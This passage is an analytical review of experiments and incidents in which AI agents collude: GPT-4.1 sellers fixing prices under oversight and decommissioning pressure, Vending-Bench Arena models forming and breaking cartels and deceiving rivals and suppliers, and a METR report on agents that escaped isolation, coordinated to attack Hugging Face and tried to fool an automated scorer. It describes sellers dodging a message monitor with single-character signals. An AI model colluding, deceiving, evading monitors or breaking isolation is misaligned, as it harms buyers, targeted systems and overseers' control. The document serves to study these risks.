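The sellers in this comparison used GPT-4.1, and each condition had ten sessions. The other three conditions in the table changed the sellers' instructions or monitored their messages. Profits are totals for all five sellers, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
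| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Messages and pressure for high margins | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 (326 to 579) |

When sellers could send messages, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Without messages, they stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that buyers paid more is modest. Agrawal and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues also found higher prices when sellers could talk.

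The sellers do not seem to have profited from talking. Their average profit was lower with messages, although the estimate for silent sellers is too uncertain to establish a loss. Higher asking prices probably reduced their sales. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. By the same rough calculation, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 without messages to $410 with them.

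This differs from the usual cartel, in which sellers take money from buyers, because every missed trade wastes $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared. A well-run cartel would ask for a high price and still make its sales, which is difficult when buyers can wait. The sellers with messages profited more from their high asking prices towards the end, so they might have done better in a longer game.

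Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price of $92 is therefore not evidence of collusion by itself, and the comparison with silent sellers is more informative. Even the silent sellers could signal somewhat, since they saw each other's asking prices and could lower their own by a cent to show they wanted to cooperate.

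The study also used a language model to rate, from 1 to 4, how much each seller's written reasoning showed an attempt to coordinate. The model did not see the messages, and its ratings were significantly higher when sellers could talk. This supports the idea that the channel changed the sellers' intentions. However, the prompt told sellers with a channel to plan a message to the others, which may have made them write more about the other sellers whether or not they meant to collude.

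### Monitoring and pressure

In the oversight condition, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. Another agent read their messages every round and scored them for collusion. If it gave the highest score, all the sellers could send at most five characters per message and received a further warning.

The average trade price fell to about what it was without messages, or slightly lower. Sellers still tried to coordinate with single characters, such as a downward arrow that seemed to mean "lower your prices". One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The experiment doesn't show whether the monitoring, the threat or the shorter messages lowered prices. The overseer read only the messages, so it would not have noticed sellers coordinating through their asking prices, as Q-learners do without exchanging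 messages.

In the pressure condition, the seller's chief executive warned it in a note that management was tracking its average trade price and would decommission it for poor margins. Prices rose above $96 with or without oversight. But without oversight, the sellers made only about 23 trades per session, and their average profit was lower than without the note. The note gave them a reason to put price per trade ahead of total profit, so they may have been responding sensibly to a badly chosen goal.

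Pressure therefore had a larger effect on price than the channel did. Since every seller under pressure could send messages, we cannot tell how much the messages contributed. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the note may simply have made each seller reluctant to lower its price.

The choice of model also affected prices. In a separate experiment where all sellers could talk, the average trade price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which were more willing to compromise with buyers. That difference is about as large as the one between talking and silent sellers.

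*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, reports that every model tested formed cartels. The agents could send messages or stay silent, and they used messages to fix prices even though the prompts did not suggest collusion. Since all of the agents could communicate, we do not know what prices they would have reached without messages.

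### Competing vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests language models by letting them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Each tries to finish with as much money as possible.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in one set of six games in 2026. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. As soon as its rivals agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement.

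Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin to undercut Opus, and it won customers. Its proposal was no more credible than a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two competed repeatedly, which limited Sol's gain because Opus noticed and responded within a day.

Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. According to TechFeed, Opus abandoned one agreement with Kimi and did not tell Kimi for a week, during which both rivals undercut it. Kimi would probably have done better that week if it had never agreed. If so, this was manipulation, but confirming it would require running the same game without email.

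A model does not necessarily benefit from proposing a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable finished behind both, though it might have done even worse without the agreements.

In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. By our calculation, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten if the models were equally likely to collude. Fable also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and its emails were more than twice as likely to propose coordination, so email volume explains only part of the difference.

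The newest results, by contrast, show that being able to email competitors is not enough to produce a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded, although all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

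GPT-6 Sol had averaged $14,428 when it ran a machine by itself, but the single-player game removes the competitors as well as their emails, so this figure does not isolate the effect of email. That would require a game with the same competitors, locations and suppliers but no email between the machines. Without that comparison, a price rise during a cartel is hard to interpret. In an earlier Arena round, the price of bottled water reached $3 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that its "pricing coordination worked", as Futurism reported. The coordination may have raised the price, but competing sellers can also reach high prices by watching each other.

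Only a few games support each of these results, and the models knew that they were in a simulation. Some may have treated price fixing as part of a game. The simulated management received complaints but never intervened, so the risk of being caught gave the models little reason to avoid price fixing.

### Communication between deployed agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the agents' part in the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

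Agents shared information, divided up work and assigned each other tasks. METR concludes that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This is reasonable given the records, but nobody ran the same agents without a shared channel, so we cannot say how many would have attempted an attack by themselves or how far they would have got.

The agents that did not communicate are a poor control group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. They may have been more likely to misbehave even if they had never found each other. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the long transcripts, and it describes these agents as often unreliable.

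It is also unclear whether the agents' interests conflicted. Each had its own task, but METR says that those with impossible tasks shared the goal of deceiving the automated scorer into passing them. A method that worked for one could help the others, and nothing in METR's account suggests that one agent's success reduced another's score. Agents in that position have little reason to mislead each other. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. A self-interested agent would do this only if it expected enough in return.
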